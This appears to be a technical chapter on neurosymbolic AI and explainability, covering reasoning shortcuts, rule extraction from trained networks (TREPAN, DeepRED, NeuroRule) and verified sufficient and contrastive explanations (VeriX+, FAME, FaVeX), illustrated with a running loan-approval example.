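They compared an independent network with two alternatives. The joint network assigns a probability to each combination of digits. The sequential network reads the first digit, then uses that reading to help read the second. Both alternatives were trained to spread probability evenly over the readings that fit the rule. Calibration error measures the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

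| Network | Exclusive-or: labels right | Exclusive-or: concepts right | Exclusive-or: calibration error | Task without shortcuts: concepts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 99.8% | 45.0% | 55.0% | 99.9% |
| Joint | 99.7% | 45.6% | 6.6% | 75.7% |
| Sequential | 99.9% | 51.0% | 10.2% | 88.8% |

The alternatives identify the digits no better in the exclusive-or task, but their probabilities show that these identifications are guesses. Their disadvantage is in the last column, where the intended reading can be learned and the independent network learns it best. This seems a strong case against independence where shortcuts exist, but not a reason to abandon it everywhere. BEARS, a method from 2024, trains several independent networks to find different readings and combines their predictions, which provides a similar warning.

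### What the remedies need

BDD-OIA tests for the problem on real images of driving scenes. The network predicts 21 yes-or-no concepts from each image, such as whether there is an obstacle, and rules derive from these which of four actions are possible: moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA with several remedies. They also used MNIST-EvenOdd, a digit-sum task whose training data contain only 16 of the 100 pairs of digits. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of a network's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

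| Training | BDD-OIA: actions | BDD-OIA: concepts | EvenOdd: sums | EvenOdd: digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and rules only | 71.4 | 39.4 | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Plus a penalty for neglecting some concept values | 72.1 | 48.1 | 98.1 | 0.1 |
| Plus some concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 | 84.9 | 0.1 |
| Plus both | 68.3 | 61.7 | 91.9 | 88.0 |

The penalty needs no extra labels, and on EvenOdd it greatly improved the sums, but the network still did not learn to recognize any digit reliably. The sums alone would not have revealed this failure. On BDD-OIA, adding concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points but lowered the action score by three. A network that learned its concepts from concept labels alone had a concept score of 60.3, so the rules added almost nothing to concept quality on that dataset.

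Weak supervision is meant to avoid the need for concept labels, so a practical remedy should use as few as possible. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use as little as one labelled example per concept. Their network maps each image to a point in space, and the labelled examples of a concept determine a reference point called its prototype. The closer an image is to a prototype, the higher the probability assigned to that concept. Training then adjusts the network to satisfy the rules, while the prototypes keep similar images together. With one example per concept, this raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 4 to 96 on MNIST-EvenOdd, and from 25 to 94 on a task about patterns of coloured shapes. The method relies on images of the same concept clustering together, which is more likely for digits than for the many different things that can block a road.

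Choosing the labels well also helps. In one of Takemura and colleagues' examples, eight readings of four digits fit the rules, and two labels are enough to identify the right one. But on BDD-OIA, their procedure for removing shortcuts one at a time had to fix all 21 concepts.

Training a network on several tasks at once avoids the need for concept labels, but it requires a second rule about the same concepts and labels for that rule's output. For example, the sum and product of two numbers together determine the numbers, apart from their order. On a small set of digit pairs, Marconato and colleagues found that DeepProbLog scored 0 on the digits when trained on sums, 37.6 when trained on products and 99.8 when trained on both. Using the same network to read each concept separately needs no additional labels, but the concepts must be of the same kind. This works for a row of digits, but not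 for a scene in which one concept is a red light and another is a pedestrian.

Better training methods can't choose between readings that fit equally well. On MNIST-Half, Takemura and Inoue's matrix method identified 41% of digits, which is the share of 0s and 1s in the test images. These are the only digits that the equations determine. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the intended reading, but accuracy rose just to 68%. Two more equations, though logically redundant, raised it to 99.5%. DeepProbLog stayed at 0.2% throughout. No reading that fits the equations could score so low, so a reasoning shortcut can't explain its failure.

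*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer approach in which networks get the meanings of their named concepts from pretrained language and vision-language models, so nobody has to label images by hand. If the pretrained model represents a concept incorrectly, the new network may inherit the error.

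## Rules that describe a whole network

Rule extraction starts with a trained network and produces rules that describe what it does, whereas in weak supervision people write the rules first and then train a network to fit them. The extracted rules form a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network, and people may use it to understand or replace the network.

Researchers have worked on rule extraction since the late 1980s. In *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) classified the existing methods, mainly by how much of the network each one uses. "Decompositional" methods use the weights to derive rules for individual units. "Pedagogical" methods treat the network as a black box and use only its outputs for chosen inputs. "Eclectic" methods combine the two approaches. Tickle, Andrews and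 colleagues (1998) extended the scheme to recurrent networks, which contain loops.

### Reading the weights

Suppose a unit has three inputs, each either 0 or 1 and each with a weight of 4, and switches on when the weighted sum exceeds a threshold of 7. The sum is 4 when one input is 1 and 8 when two are, so the unit is on exactly when at least two inputs are 1.

Early methods searched for every minimal set of inputs that could switch a unit on and wrote a separate rule for each. That gives three rules here, but the number grows very quickly. Written as separate rules, "at least 5 of 10" becomes 252 rules with five conditions each, and "at least 10 of 20" becomes 184,756 rules. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, proposed looking directly for M-of-N rules.

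Training rarely produces equal weights, so their method must first make them equal. For example, a unit might have weights of 4.1, 4.0, 3.9, 0.3 and 0.1 and a threshold of 7.

1. Group similar weights. Here the groups are {4.1, 4.0, 3.9} and {0.3, 0.1}.
2. Replace each weight with its group's average, which is 4 for the strong group and 0.2 for the weak one.
3. Remove groups that can't affect whether the unit is on. The weak inputs add at most 0.4, so one strong input still falls short of 7, and two strong inputs exceed it without help. The method also removes groups that make no difference on any training example.
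4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds, because the earlier steps may have changed when some units switch on.
5. Write each unit as a weighted count. This one is on if 4 × (number of active strong inputs) > 7.
6. Simplify the count where possible, in this case to "at least 2 of 3".

Simplifying can produce several rules for one unit. Towell and Shavlik give the example of a unit with four inputs of weight 5.1, three inputs of weight 3.5 and a threshold of 10. The unit is on if at least two of the first four inputs are active, if at least one of those four and at least two of the other three are active, or if all of the other three are active.

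The method assumes that every unit is almost fully on or fully off, which isn't true of the loan network, where h₁ can take any value from 0 to 2. The method also assumes that training doesn't change what the units mean. Towell and Shavlik built their networks from biologists' rules, so each important unit started with a name, which they reused in the extracted rules. They found that the meanings usually stayed stable, but a network can fit its training data even when its units no longer mean what their names say, a problem known as a reasoning shortcut.

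They tested the method on two DNA tasks. One was to recognise promoters, short sequences at which a cell starts to read a gene. The other was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between DNA that the cell keeps and DNA it cuts out when it makes a protein. The M-of-N rules matched the network's answer on 99% of the training examples for promoters and 93% for splice junctions. The older kind of method produced 322 and 364 rules for the two tasks, which agreed with the network only about 87% of the time. On new examples, the M-of-N rules were about as accurate as the networks.

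However, the M-of-N rules reproduced few of the networks' mistakes. When a network was wrong, the rules gave the same answer with a probability of 0.10 for promoters and 0.31 for splice junctions. An analyst who used the rules to look for a network's errors would miss most of them, despite the rules' high overall fidelity.

### Querying the network

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced TREPAN, which builds a decision tree from a network's answers without looking at its weights. Each internal node of the tree tests the input, and each leaf gives a class. Programs that learn trees from data have fewer examples to use at each level, because every test divides the examples between two branches. To avoid this shortage, TREPAN can generate as many new inputs as it needs and label them with the network's answers.

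Suppose it has divided loan applicants at an income of 0.5, with approval above and refusal below. On evenly spread applicants, the network disagrees with 16% of the approvals and 25% of the refusals. TREPAN multiplies the share of inputs that reach each branch by the share that the branch gets wrong, which gives 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08 for high incomes and 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 for low ones. It therefore expands the low-income branch first, as follows:

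1. Generate applicants with incomes below 0.5 until there are at least 1,000 examples in the branch, and run the network on them.
2. Find the single test that best separates approvals from refusals, such as "savings at least 0.8".
3. Try to improve this test by turning it into an M-of-N test. TREPAN adds one condition at a time, and either keeps the required number the same or raises it by one.
4. Create a branch for each outcome. If further queries show that a branch almost certainly has at least 95% of its inputs in one class, make it a leaf. Otherwise put it in the queue for expansion.

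With the simple savings test, the tree's fidelity rises from about 80% to 82%. TREPAN continues until the queue is empty or the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 tests in Craven and Shavlik's experiments. The table compares TREPAN's trees with those of C4.5, a standard program that learns trees from the original data.

| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity | Tests in tree (C4.5 / TREPAN) |
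|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 / 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 / 10.0 |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 / 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were smaller than C4.5's and more accurate, although the difference in accuracy for promoters wasn't statistically significant. Some of their tests were more complicated, because an M-of-N test can list many conditions.

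TREPAN works with any kind of classifier, but its results depend on the inputs it generates. It draws each feature's value separately from the values in the training data. If people with large savings hardly ever have large debts, it will still generate many applicants who have both, and part of the tree may describe how the network treats applicants who rarely occur in reality.

### Several layers

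Most methods that use a network's internal workings could handle only one hidden layer. *DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) extended one of these, CRED, to deeper networks. Starting at the output, it learns decision trees that describe each layer in terms of the layer before it, and then combines the trees.

The loan network has just one hidden layer, but it is enough to show the procedure. Suppose the tree for the output yields the rule "if h₁ ≥ 0.5 and h₂ ≤ 0.25, approve". DeepRED then runs the training examples through the network, records whether each of these two conditions holds, and learns a tree for each condition from the inputs. Say these trees find that

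- h₁ ≥ 0.5 if b ≥ 0.5 and a ≥ 0.5, or if b < 0.5 and a ≥ 0.75;
- h₂ ≤ 0.25 if d ≤ 0.25, or if d > 0.25 and b ≥ 0.75.

Substituting them into the approval rule gives 2 × 2 = 4 combinations. One requires savings both below 0.5 and at least 0.75, so DeepRED deletes it. In another, "b ≥ 0.5" is redundant beside "b ≥ 0.75". Three approval rules remain:

- a ≥ 0.5, b ≥ 0.5 and d ≤ 0.25
- a ≥ 0.5, b ≥ 0.75 and d > 0.25
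- a ≥ 0.75, b < 0.5 and d ≤ 0.25

With more hidden layers, DeepRED repeats the substitution until only inputs are left. Each substitution can multiply the number of rules, which limits the method. Zilke and colleagues had to abort 46% of 141 runs on five small networks, mostly because the merging step used up 10 gigabytes of memory. Only 4 of 21 runs finished on a network that distinguished handwritten 1s from other digits, which had just 15 hidden units but 784 input pixels. All four first removed pixels the network could do without. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) presents a later method, ECLAIRE, whose running time grows only polynomially.

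Zilke and colleagues tested DeepRED, which uses a network's layers to extract rules, on a network that determined whether an odd number of its eight inputs were on. Given 150 of the 256 possible inputs, DeepRED extracted rules that matched the network on all the rest. C4.5, which used only the network's outputs for the same 150 inputs, did no better than chance on new ones. The network combined its inputs in pairs, so DeepRED needed examples of every combination within a pair but not every combination of all eight inputs. When a network had learned a function that suits a decision tree, C4.5 produced shorter and more faithful rules than DeepRED.

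### Fidelity and size

DeepRED's perfect description of the eight-input network consists of 128 rules with eight conditions each, and no shorter set of plain conjunctions is exact. If rules can state how many inputs are on, four are enough, because the answer is yes when exactly 1, 3, 5 or 7 inputs are on. The length of a faithful description therefore depends on the rule language as well as the network, and some networks may have no short description in any available language. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) searched for M-of-N rules in the inner layers of image networks and often found none that were both simple and accurate.

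People therefore usually accept a shorter description that is sometimes wrong. Consider this one for the loan network:

- If 2a + b ≥ 1.25, the bank approves the loan.
- If 2a + b < 1.25, the bank refuses it.

The description agrees with the network on 92% of evenly spread applicants, which is about as good as TREPAN's trees. The refusal rule is sound, but the approval rule fails for 13% of the applicants it covers, such as (1, 0, 1). The failures are systematic because the description leaves out debt. The network refuses every applicant with no savings and the maximum debt, while the description approves those with an income of at least 0.625. A regulator who relied on the 92% fidelity could conclude that the bank ignores debt.

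### Evolving short rule sets

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) searches for rules by simulated evolution. It starts with 100 rule sets and, over 200 generations, combines and randomly alters those that agree most often with the network. A second objective favours rule sets with fewer conditions. The paper tests the method on three medical datasets, using networks with 48 hidden units.

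In one version of the experiment, they trained the networks on patients whose measurements all lay in the middle 80% of the data. They then tested the networks and the rules on other such patients ("typical") and on patients with more extreme measurements. The table gives average accuracies over ten runs, and the average number of conditions in a rule set with and without the second objective.

| Dataset | Typical: network | Typical: rules | Extreme: network | Extreme: rules | Conditions (with / without) |
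|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 100% | 94.7% | 75.9% | 92.5% | 1.5 / 38.6 |
| Heart disease | 88.8% | 89.3% | 77.7% | 84.8% | 7.0 / 132.4 |
| Diabetes | 74.9% | 72.4% | 69.2% | 69.8% | 5.8 / 102.9 |

The rule sets are very short given their accuracy. But when the training data came from the middle 95%, the breast cancer network scored 98.7% on extreme patients and the rules scored 93.0%.

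Kodavanti and colleagues count conditions instead of rules, and they report how often the finished rules are right but not how often they agree with the network (their fidelity). The breast cancer network made no errors on typical patients, so the rules' accuracy of 94.7% on those patients is also their fidelity. On extreme patients, the rules were right 16.6 percentage points more often than the network, so the two must have disagreed on at least 16.6% of these patients. Departing from the network made the rules better for diagnosing these patients but less faithful as an explanation of the network.

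When several of NeuroRule's rules apply to a patient, each adds its weight to the total for a class, and the rule set picks the class with the highest total. A rule that ends in "then healthy" may therefore apply to a patient whom the whole set classifies as ill.

When the original data were no longer available, Kodavanti and colleagues generated random patients and used the network's answers for them. This usually lowered accuracy, for example from 90.0% to 83.5% on typical heart patients when they didn't limit the number of conditions in the rules. They suggest that accuracy fell because the rules had to imitate the network in regions with little training data, where its answers were poor.

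Another recent approach changes how the network learns so that rules can match it exactly. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, pushes weights towards whole numbers during training, so that units become operations of Łukasiewicz's fuzzy logic. On MONK-3, an artificial benchmark about classifying robots, one such network was exactly equivalent to a formula with two features, body shape and jacket colour. The formula therefore has perfect fidelity, although both it and the network misclassify 2.8% of the robots. An engineer has to train the network this way from the start, so the method can't explain existing networks.

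### Consistent and exhaustive rule sets

We can find some faults in a set of rules without examining the network. Suppose a method extracts two rules from a network that decides loan applications: "income at least 0.9 implies approval" and "debt at least 0.9 implies refusal". An applicant with an income and a debt of 0.95 would have to be both approved and refused. No network can obey both rules, so at least one must be false of the network they came from. Wurm calls a set of rules consistent if some network obeys all of them.

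He calls a set of rules exhaustive if it leaves at most one permitted output for every input. The rules "if x ≤ 0, the output is 0" and "if x ≥ 0, the output is 0" are consistent and exhaustive, since only the constant function 0 obeys both. The first rule alone is not exhaustive, because ReLU(x) obeys it too. Monotonicity rules by themselves are always consistent and never exhaustive, because every constant function satisfies them.

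Testing whether a set of propositional, oblique or M-of-N rules is exhaustive is co-NP-hard, and so is testing whether it is consistent. To prove the result for exhaustiveness, Wurm starts with a 3-SAT formula and writes rules that require an output of 0 wherever the formula is false. The constant function 0 always obeys these rules. If the formula has a solution, a function with a different output there also obeys them, so the rules are exhaustive exactly when the formula has no solution.

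Wurm also proves that a finite set of these rules can't determine a ReLU network's exact output on every input unless the network is constant. If the network isn't constant, its score varies within some small region where each rule applies either to every input or to none. A second network can give the same scores in that region but at slightly different inputs. The rules restrict only which scores may occur, so the second network satisfies them too.

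A network's decisions are easier to describe exactly than its scores. The inequalities 2a + b ≥ 1.25 and 2a + 2b − d ≥ 1.25 determine the loan network's decision for every applicant. A decision tree also assigns exactly one class to each input, so TREPAN's descriptions can't contradict themselves or leave an input out, but they can still be wrong about which class the network assigns.

### Whether a surrogate explains the network

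In a 2019 paper, Cynthia Rudin argued that researchers should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. In Leandro's summary, explanations added afterwards only approximate the model and can be systematically wrong without anyone noticing. The loan description without debt has this fault, because its rules perfectly explain its own decisions but the bank uses the network's decisions.

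One reply is that people can check the rules against the network. Each extracted rule has the same form as a requirement, so a verifier can try to prove it. Thrun (1995) built verification into rule extraction in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, thirty years before Wurm wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had tried to verify extracted rules.

Thrun's network modelled a five-jointed robot arm mounted on a table, and the rules had to state which joint angles were safe. The method picks a random position and finds whether the network classifies it as safe or unsafe. It then widens the permitted range of each angle a little at a time, as long as it can prove that every combination of angles within the ranges has the same class. To prove this, it assumes the opposite class and calculates which values each unit could then have, working both forwards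 and backwards through the layers. If no values are possible, the rule is sound.

One sound rule, which covered 17.1% of all positions, was that the arm is safe whenever the second joint is at most 90.5° and the third at most 27.3°. The first 10 rules covered 30% of positions, the first 1,000 covered 62%, and the first 10,000 covered 84%. Each rule describes a box, and because the boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved, no finite number of boxes can cover every position. Thrun wrote that "Neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that accurate, compact rules would ever exist for arbitrary networks.

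Checking would improve the loan description too. A verifier would refute the approval rule, which becomes sound once it also requires debt to be no higher than savings. The two rules then cover 73% of applicants, and the regulator can see which applicants they leave out instead of trusting a wrong answer. Checking therefore seems a good answer to the worry about hidden errors, at least for networks small enough to verify. It doesn't show how the network reaches its decisions, because a network that worked differently could satisfy the same rules.

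Verification also doesn't answer Rudin's other point, that people could use an interpretable model in the first place. The NeuroRule experiments give this some support. Kodavanti and colleagues also evolved short rule sets directly from the patient data, without a network. On typical patients, these were right 95.3% of the time for breast cancer, 88.7% for heart disease and 72.7% for diabetes, within a percentage point of the rules from the network. A hospital that wanted readable rules for these tasks would hardly need the network. In Craven and Shavlik's heart disease experiment, however, the network helped produce a better interpretable model, which could then replace it. The tree extracted from the network was almost 11 percentage points more accurate than the tree C4.5 learned from the data.

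## Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations for one decision

A bank applicant wants to understand the decision on their own application. An explanation of that one decision can be shorter than a description of the whole network and still have no exceptions. It can list the details of the application that guarantee the outcome, or the details that would have to change to reverse it.

### Two kinds of explanation

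Suppose a network N puts an input v in class c. A set S of features is sufficient if

for all x: xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S ⇒ class(N(x)) = c.

A sufficient set of features gives a rule of the usual form, whose precondition copies the values of those features from v. The set of all features is always sufficient but explains nothing, so people look for a sufficient reason, which is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. Many papers call this an abductive explanation, because abduction means reasoning from an observation back to facts that would account for it.

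A contrastive explanation is a minimal set C of features that can change the decision while all the others stay as they are:

there is an x with xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i outside C, and class(N(x)) ≠ c.

The loan network approves the applicant (1, 0.5, 0.2), who has the top income, middling savings and little debt. The table shows what happens when some of these values stay fixed and the others take their worst values.

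| Fixed | Worst case for the rest | Score | Approval guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | savings 0, debt 1 | 0 | No |
| Savings and debt | income 0 | 0 | No |
| Income and savings | debt 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Income and debt | savings 0 | 0.8 | Yes |

The sufficient reasons are therefore {income, savings} and {income, debt}. The contrastive explanations are {income} and {savings, debt}, because changing income alone or changing savings and debt together can lead to refusal, but changing only savings or only debt can't.

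A contrastive explanation identifies which features could change the decision, but not by how much they must change. Here, the bank would refuse the applicant if income fell below 0.375, or if debt rose above 0.75 plus twice the savings. When a classifier has more than two outcomes, the new decision may not be the one the applicant wants. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) gives the example of a bank that offers a large loan, a small loan or none. Someone offered a small loan who wants a large one should ask for a contrastive explanation that treats "small loan" and "no loan" as a single class, so that any change of class results in a large loan.

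### How the two kinds are related

Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. If a sufficient reason S and a contrastive explanation C had no features in common, changing the features in C could change the decision while those in S stayed fixed, which is impossible because S guarantees the decision.

Conversely, if a set of features includes at least one from every contrastive explanation, changing the features outside it can't change the decision, so the set is sufficient. A hitting set of a family of sets shares at least one element with each of them. The sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and the contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons. For the applicant above, a set that hits both {income} and {savings, debt} must contain income and either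 savings or debt. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) uses this relation, which builds on work by Reiter from 1987, to list the explanations of a decision systematically.

The same argument connects explanations to adversarial examples, inputs that differ only slightly from a given one but get a different class. The features that an adversarial example changes always contain a contrastive explanation, so every sufficient reason must include at least one of those features. If an attack succeeds by changing a single pixel, we know without running a verifier that every sufficient reason includes that pixel.

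### Removing one feature at a time

Shih, Choi and Darwiche introduced sufficient reasons in 2018, under the name "PI-explanations", for classifiers based on Bayesian networks, which calculate the probability of a class from the observed features. They first compiled the whole classifier into a decision graph and then read explanations off the graph. The graph can be exponentially large. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, avoided the compilation and applied the idea to ReLU networks. They encoded the network as inequalities with yes-no variables, as a verifier does, and asked a solver one question per feature:

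1. Let S be the set of all features.
2. Take the next feature i, and ask whether S without i is still sufficient.
3. If it is, remove i from S. Otherwise keep it.
4. Return to step 2 until every feature has had its turn.

On the loan applicant, the algorithm makes three calls.

| Feature to free | Question for the verifier | Answer | Still fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Can an applicant with savings 0.5 and debt 0.2 be refused? | Yes, (0, 0.5, 0.2) | income, savings, debt |
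| Savings | Can an applicant with income 1 and debt 0.2 be refused? | No | income, debt |
| Debt | Can an applicant with income 1 be refused? | Yes, (1, 0, 1) | income, debt |

The result is {income, debt}. If debt had its turn before savings, the result would be {income, savings}.

One pass is enough to make the set minimal. The algorithm keeps income because freeing it allows a counterexample. Later steps only free more features, so that counterexample remains possible and income can never be removed.

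Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on twelve datasets with 9 to 32 features, using networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Computing an explanation took less than a second on average with the better of their two solvers. The explanations kept about 60% of the features, though some needed only one and others needed all of them.

Ignatiev and colleagues compared their results with those of Shih, Choi and Darwiche on a dataset that records how members of the US Congress voted on 16 issues. The task is to tell Republicans from Democrats. For one Republican, the smallest explanations of the Bayesian classifier's decision needed nine votes, while explanations of four neural networks' decisions needed three to five. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that neural networks may generalise better, but the comparison can't show this, because the explanations describe different classifiers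 and a short explanation means only that a few votes are enough to determine the decision.

Images were much harder to explain. For networks that distinguished two handwritten digits, such as 1 and 3, an explanation took 52.86 seconds on average and kept 63.92% of the 784 pixels, or about 500. Which pixels it kept depended on the order of removal. Starting at the top left corner and working down left the bottom of the image, while starting with the pixels farthest from the centre left the middle. Both explanations are correct, but Ignatiev and colleagues admit that the first gives no reasonable hint of why the image is a 1. Even the better-looking explanations didn't follow the shape of the 1, because they needed pixels elsewhere to rule out a 3.

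### Minimal and smallest

A minimal set can be larger than necessary. For example, the bank refuses an applicant with low income, no savings and the maximum debt, (0.1, 0, 1). Income alone is a sufficient reason, since 2a + b can't exceed 1.2 and approval requires 1.25. Savings and debt together are also sufficient, because even the maximum income gives a score of 0. If the deletion algorithm tries income first, it removes income and ends with {savings, debt}. This set is minimal because removing either feature would make it insufficient, but it is twice the size of {income}.

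To find the smallest set, it isn't enough to check that no feature can leave the current one. Someone has to rule out every smaller set, including those with completely different features. Ignatiev and colleagues do this by collecting counterexamples. On the refused applicant, a run might go as follows:

- Fix nothing. The verifier finds an applicant who gets the loan and differs in all three features, so the answer must contain at least one of them.
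- Fix savings. The verifier finds (1, 0, 0), which differs in income and debt, so the answer must contain one of these.
- Fix debt, which hits both sets found so far. The verifier finds (1, 1, 1), which differs in income and savings.
- Fix income, the only single feature that hits all three sets. The verifier proves refusal, and the search ends.

At each step the algorithm proposes a smallest set of features that includes at least one from every contrastive explanation found so far, so the first proposed set that is sufficient is also a smallest sufficient set. But the number of steps can grow exponentially with the number of features, whereas the deletion algorithm needs at most one call per feature. Deciding whether a sufficient set of at most k features exists is a problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, above NP and co-NP.

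In the experiments, searching for the smallest explanations instead of minimal ones took much longer and gained little. On a hepatitis dataset with 19 features, minimal explanations had 11.4 features on average and took 0.06 seconds to find, while the smallest had 9.4 and took 2.89 seconds. The search for smallest explanations didn't finish within half an hour on three of the twelve datasets, and it found none within an hour on the digit images.

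### Rival explanations

Since the sufficient reason found depends on the order in which features are removed, a critic can fairly ask why anyone should accept that one when there may be many others. If a network approves anyone who meets at least 10 of 20 conditions, an applicant who meets all 20 has 184,756 sufficient reasons, each with 10 features. The choice may also matter to the person who receives the explanation. A bank could truthfully tell the applicant (1, 0.5, 0.2) that income and savings guaranteed the loan, and so give the impression that its network ignores debt.

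Darwiche answers this by combining all the sufficient reasons in one formula, the complete reason. It is the weakest condition that guarantees the decision and that "and" and "or" can build from the applicant's own values. For the loan applicant, it is

income = 1 and (savings = 0.5 or debt = 0.2).

Multiplying this out gives the two sufficient reasons "income = 1 and savings = 0.5" and "income = 1 and debt = 0.2". In the original form, the parts joined by "and" correspond to the contrastive explanations {income} and {savings, debt}. The bank can't hide the role of debt if it has to publish the complete reason.

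The complete reason still uses only the input's exact values, so it can make a decision look easier to change than it is. Darwiche's general reason also allows weaker conditions that the input satisfies. For example, a decision tree classifies patients by diabetes, weight and blood type, and its answer is yes for Lara, who has diabetes, is overweight and has blood type A. The complete reason is that Lara has diabetes and is either overweight or of blood type A. The general reason shows that diabetes and either blood type A or B are enough for a yes.

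General reasons improve contrastive explanations too. From an ordinary contrastive explanation, Lara learns that changing both weight and blood type could reverse the answer, but only three of the six ways to change both would reverse it. A general one specifies the changes that work, such as normal weight with type AB or O.

For the loan applicant, a weaker version of "income = 1 and savings = 0.5" is "income at least 0.625 and savings at least 0.5". This is a sound rule that covers 19% of evenly spread applicants, while hardly anyone else has exactly the original values. Another weaker version keeps income at 1 and lets savings fall to 0.125. The loan network's boundary slants, so the two thresholds can trade off in infinitely many ways. Darwiche's theory assumes that each feature has finitely many values, or that intervals can replace its numbers without changing any decision. This assumption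 holds for decision trees but not for a ReLU network with a slanting boundary.

Computing these formulas also requires a logical description of every class, which can be enormous. For large networks, people therefore usually compute only one sufficient reason and try to choose a good order in which to remove features.

### Limiting the distance

An explanation that keeps 500 of an image's 784 pixels is hardly easier to understand than the image itself. Much of the excess comes from requiring the decision to stay the same under any change to the free pixels, even from black to white. Most recent work on images therefore lets each free pixel change by at most ε, as in local robustness.

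With no limit ε on how much each value can change, a sufficient reason for approving the applicant (1, 0.5, 0.2) needs two features. If ε is 0.5, either income or savings alone is sufficient. If ε is 0.31, the explanation is empty, because no change within that limit reverses the approval. The shorter explanations guarantee less. "Savings alone" is correct at 0.5, but it would badly mislead an applicant who took it to mean that the network approves people with no income. The explanation therefore means little without the value of ε, which someone has to choose.

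A distance limit also lets researchers use fast robustness verifiers, but one call per pixel is still slow. VeriX+, a 2024 method, uses a single call to test whether a whole batch of features is irrelevant. If the verifier can't prove that it is, VeriX+ divides the batch in half and tries again. This gives the same result as testing the features one at a time, usually with fewer calls.

Features can't all be tested separately to save time, because two features that can each be freed alone may not be safe to free together. For the applicant (1, 0.5, 0.2), savings can be freed alone because the applicant's income and debt guarantee approval. Debt can also be freed alone, because income and savings guarantee approval. But freeing both allows the applicant (1, 0, 1), whom the bank refuses, so either savings or debt must stay fixed.

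Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, found a way to free features in groups without testing the groups one by one. FAME uses CROWN, which bounds the network's scores by linear formulas. For the loan network, one such bound is

s ≥ 2a + 1.5b − 0.5d − 1.5 for every applicant.

For the applicant (1, 0.5, 0.2), the right-hand side is 1.15, which exceeds the approval threshold of 0.25 by 0.9. FAME can therefore free features as long as their combined reductions to the bound stay within 0.9. Letting debt rise to 1 lowers the bound by 0.4, letting savings fall to 0 lowers it by 0.75, and letting income fall to 0 lowers it by 2. Either debt or savings could be freed alone, but freeing both would lower the bound by 1.15, which is more than 0.9. FAME frees debt, which lowers the bound least, and keeps income and savings fixed. Because the bound holds for every applicant, adding up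 the reductions is safe even when features interact.

If the bound is loose, the budget is too small and FAME keeps features it could have freed. To tighten the bounds, FAME repeats the calculation after freeing some features, while limiting how many of the others can change at once. The table compares FAME with VeriX+ on fully connected networks and on convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over the image. Pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by 0.05 on the digits and 0.01 on the traffic signs.

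| Network | VeriX+: features kept | VeriX+: time | FAME: features kept | FAME: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 14 s | 225 | 9 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 57 s | 122 | 6 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 56 s | 333 | 5 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 185 s | 322 | 7 s |

FAME was always faster and usually kept fewer features, even though VeriX+'s sets are minimal and FAME's may not be. This can happen because the two methods remove features in different orders, and a minimal set from a poor order can be larger than a non-minimal set from a good one. On the convolutional digit network, running VeriX+ on FAME's result reduced it from 122 pixels to 114 and took 34 seconds in total.

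Boumazouza and colleagues also ran FAME on a ResNet, a deeper kind of network whose connections can skip layers, trained on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. A single round of FAME freed only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels on average. Repeated rounds freed 476 and took about 32 minutes per image, but the paper gives a lower average of 241 for the full procedure. The explanations therefore kept between about half and three quarters of the image, and nobody has proved them minimal. FAME can run on this kind of network, but a person would learn little from looking at the explanations it produced.

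### When the verifier gives up

On large networks, the verifier often times out. The deletion algorithm must then keep the pixel it was testing, so the final set mixes pixels that matter with pixels whose relevance is unknown. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) introduces FaVeX, a method that sorts pixels into those it can prove irrelevant, those for which it finds a counterexample, and those it can't decide. FaVeX lets undecided pixels vary during the rest of the search, which makes counterexamples much easier to find.

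FaVeX starts with batches of pixels, as VeriX+ does, but switches to single pixels once the batches stop succeeding. When it frees a new pixel, it looks for a counterexample by taking the input that came closest to being one in the previous search and changing only that pixel. On a traffic-sign network with 100 ReLUs, these changes reduced the average time from 477 seconds with a VeriX+-style search to 30 seconds, with the same verifier and explanations of the same size.

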